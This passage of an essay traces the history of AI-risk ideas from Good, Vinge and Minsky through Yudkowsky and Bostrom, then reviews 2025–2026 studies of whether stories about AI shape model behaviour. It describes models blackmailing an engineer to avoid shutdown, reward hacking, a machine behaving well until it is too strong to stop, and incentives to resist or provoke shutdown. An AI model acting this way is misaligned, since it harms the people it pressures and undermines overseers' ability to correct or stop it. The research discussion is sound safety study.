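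He wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come when people design goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie would first ask what to wish for. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

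Butler, Good and Vinge had argued that competition would make people build dangerous machines. A treaty might restrain competitors, but laziness would tempt people even without rivals. However, Minsky gave no argument that a very slight accident would be enough. He illustrated the risk with four machines from fiction: Williamson's humanoids, HAL, Vinge's Mailman and the defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). In his own *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), he called the humanoids' goals "allegedly benevolent".

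Minsky's afterword is good evidence that Vinge's fiction reached a central figure in AI research. Minsky mentions neither Good nor Campbell, so the afterword is not evidence that their work reached him. The novella's fame also doesn't show that many researchers took the Mailman as a warning. The historian Janet Abbate writes in *True Risks?* that the novella inspired a generation of computer scientists to think in new ways about life online.

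### From the Extropian list to *Superintelligence*

*AI Risk & Opportunity* traces many later ideas to the Extropian mailing list, which started in 1991. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later publicly developed ideas from its discussions. The early years are hard to check because subscribers had agreed to keep their messages private. However, the September 1998 debate about the Singularity, which included both Bostrom and Vinge, is public.

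In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Burden (2023) writes in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the institute originally set out to build safe advanced AI and only later concentrated on the dangers. The institute's paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) begins with Good's 1965 argument and cites Vinge's 1993 essay for the word "Singularity".

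Yudkowsky and colleagues changed Good's argument slightly. In 1965 Good described a machine that designs other machines, but they describe his machine as making itself smarter. A machine that rewrites itself has to keep its goals intact, and they thought it might need to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic mistake. To keep the total risk below 1%, each change could have at most about one chance in a hundred million of going badly wrong.

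They also gave a reason to expect a machine's goals to survive as the machine changes. Asimov gave none in "The Last Question", where each computer passes its aim on to the next. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine with good goals should likewise avoid changes that would spoil them, provided that it can foresee what a change will do. But a machine with bad goals would have the same reason to refuse a correction.

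Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Burden writes that the book collected the existing arguments and that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. He suggests the publicity may have helped bring money and researchers into the field. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of the rapid progress in neural networks, which had begun two years earlier.

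Two of Bostrom's claims form a general account of what goals machines might have, which Campbell's stories lack. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom built on a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

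Researchers also analysed the off switch, which Good had discussed in 1970. Burden describes a result by Soares and colleagues about a machine that assigns a value to being switched off. Suppose that it expects its task to be worth 10, to use invented numbers. If it values being switched off at less than 10, it has a reason to protect the switch from people. If it values it at more than 10, it has a reason to make people press the switch. Setting the value at exactly 10 doesn't solve the problem either. The machine could take a gamble that yields 20 or 0 with equal chances, and provoke a shutdown whenever it loses:

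$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 15$$

That is better than the 10 it would get by working carefully, so the machine has a reason to be reckless.

### Links that remain assumptions

Neither LessWrong's wiki summary of the history nor Chalmers gives evidence that Good read Campbell's "The Last Evolution", let alone that he got the intelligence explosion from it. The wiki lists Campbell's stories, then Asimov's, then Turing and Good, an order that could suggest each influenced the next. Chalmers calls the story an antecedent, but it could have resembled Good's idea without influencing him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* doesn't connect the story with Good.

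Good clearly knew some science fiction, since he remarked in 1965 that his point was seldom made outside it. But the one relevant plot he described, in which a machine refuses to design its superior for fear of losing its job, does not match Campbell's story, where F-1 builds its superior without hesitation. Good may have read both stories.

LessWrong also says that Good based his work on von Neumann's, again without evidence. Both men wrote of a "critical size", but nuclear physicists already used the phrase for chain reactions, so each could easily have borrowed it from them.

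Good's influence is easier to show. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz repeated the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper almost word for word, changing "depends" to "may depend". He added that the machine might take over instead. He also thought that a merely intelligent person was unlikely ever to predict the machine's impact, as Vinge argued in *Omni* nine years later.

### Who was first

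Burden writes that Good "first posited" the intelligence explosion in 1965. LessWrong credits Vinge with starting the modern era of thinking about AI risk and with writing the first novel about the existential danger of self-improving AI. Muehlhauser, by contrast, argues in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that many people developed the ideas gradually over decades.

LessWrong's claim about *A Fire Upon the Deep* is doubtful. Its summary is based on Muehlhauser's work, but his timeline includes Jones's *Colossus*, published 26 years before Vinge's novel, in which a computer improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Burden's date is too late as well, since Good had already predicted in 1959 an "explosion" of machines designing better machines.

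The texts support Muehlhauser about the idea, which others had before Good. In 1929 Wright described machines that designed their offspring, and in 1930 Campbell explained how machines might begin to design machines. Von Neumann spoke in 1949 of machines whose descendants grow more complex, and in 1951 Turing said he expected machines to take control. But none of them argued, as Good did in 1965, that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity must also be better at designing machines. Good therefore has a strong claim to that argument.

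A historian's method can also bias the conclusion. Anyone who searches for precursors of an idea will usually find some, which makes the idea's development look gradual. A historian who starts from a famous quotation will tend to treat its author as the originator.

A reader of the timeline doubted that it mattered who came first. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach these conclusions independently. Frequent independent discovery would show that people reach the conclusions easily, but not that the conclusions are true. Some of the people in the timeline were also not independent of each other. Turing referred his audience to Butler, and Good had worked with Turing.

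Another reader complained that the timeline left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader answered that people seldom criticise an idea before it becomes popular. This is a fair reply, so we can infer little from the shortage of early critics about how many people would have disagreed.

### The objection that it is science fiction

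Many of these ideas appeared in fiction first, and Vinge wrote novels, so critics can dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The astronomer Martin Rees came close to doing so in his book *Our Final Century*. Burden quotes him as placing Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Rees also compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

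Burden considers this scepticism reasonable because the early writers had no formal framework or observations to support such large claims. That is a better objection than the comparison with the Rapture. Lack of evidence is a reason to doubt a claim, whereas a resemblance to religion or fiction doesn't show whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, but he also described a time machine, which nobody has built.

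The origin of a belief matters if the believer has no other support for it. Someone who expects robots to revolt only because of films has no good reason to expect it, and a million people who expect it because of the same films add no evidence. But critics can examine the premises of Good's argument one at a time, as Chalmers did, without asking where Good got the idea.

Fiction can also help people reason about consequences. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" shows that a rule to guard people from harm could take away most of what they enjoy. A reader can check this by thinking about the rule, without believing that anyone will ever build the story's robots. Philosophers use invented cases in the same way.

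This works for finding out what a rule implies, but not for judging how likely an outcome is. Detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a plot needs ten events in a row, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of only about 11%:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

A more serious criticism is that stories mislead people about the kind of danger to expect. Writers need conflict and characters readers can understand, so they have reason to invent machines with human motives that turn on their makers. All four machines in Minsky's afterword override people in some way. People who have learned about AI from such plots may watch for hatred or ambition and overlook a machine that has neither. They may also decide there is no danger, because real machines plainly don't resent us.

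Yudkowsky and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that a "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status as primates might, is science fiction. They fear instead that a powerful machine could be indifferent to people. People need energy and other scarce resources to live, and the machine might use those resources for something else. It might also behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop.

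This version of the danger requires a machine that pursues a goal very consistently, though not a humanlike one. Burden points out that people often don't pursue goals that consistently, so human-level intelligence evidently doesn't depend on doing so. Whether more advanced machines would is an open question.

The criticism also applies less to the stories in this history than to popular films. In Campbell's "Twilight", perfect machines go on serving people who have lost their curiosity, and in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines take control out of concern for humanity, so neither danger involves hatred.

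### Do stories about dangerous AI change real models?

Stories can now affect machines more directly, because companies train language models on human writing, including fiction. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a test, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It says Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

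Anthropic was less cautious in public. *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) quotes the company as saying that the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in ...". The headline of Leistner's (2026) Euronews report, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, narrows this to stories.

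Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in a similar test had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation. They also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. But we can't always infer a problem's cause from what fixes it. Aspirin relieves headaches, for example, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. To test whether science fiction was the cause, they would have had to train a model without it.

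Training that used no stories worked at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests, including one for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this to about 1% by training on conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

If the explanation is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence that machines will work out for themselves that they need to survive, since the model may have been imitating a character. The behaviour would still be harmful, because a threat to reveal an engineer's secrets is just as bad for the engineer if the model learned blackmail from a novel.

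In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch and varied the texts about AI in the training data. For one model, they removed most such texts, including those about villains like HAL. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction. Each model answered thousands of questions with two options, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what people would want from an AI. The added documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

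| Texts about AI in the training data | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of them removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points, and only on questions like the ones they covered. Random answering would score 50%, so even the model with added bad examples showed no real preference for misbehaving.

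Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that has had more experience of it.

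These results don't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because Tice and colleagues removed serious discussion of AI along with the stories. They also trained each model only once and tested it by having it choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people should stop writing about dangerous machines. Adding good examples worked much better than removing texts, and it lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

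In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how it is scored during training. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could make the models exploit such flaws more or less often. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

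Stories may influence an AI's behavior even if they contain no machines. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of these, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

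The researchers also found that the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. After training on stories about both helpful and dismissive people, it mostly copied the helpful ones' odd habits. If this extends to fictional machines, a murderous robot may influence an AI assistant less than a considerate adviser who occasionally takes revenge. But the researchers used AI-generated stories with hardly any plot and trained the model on nothing else at that stage. Ordinary novels are a small part of a model's training text, so their influence could be much weaker.
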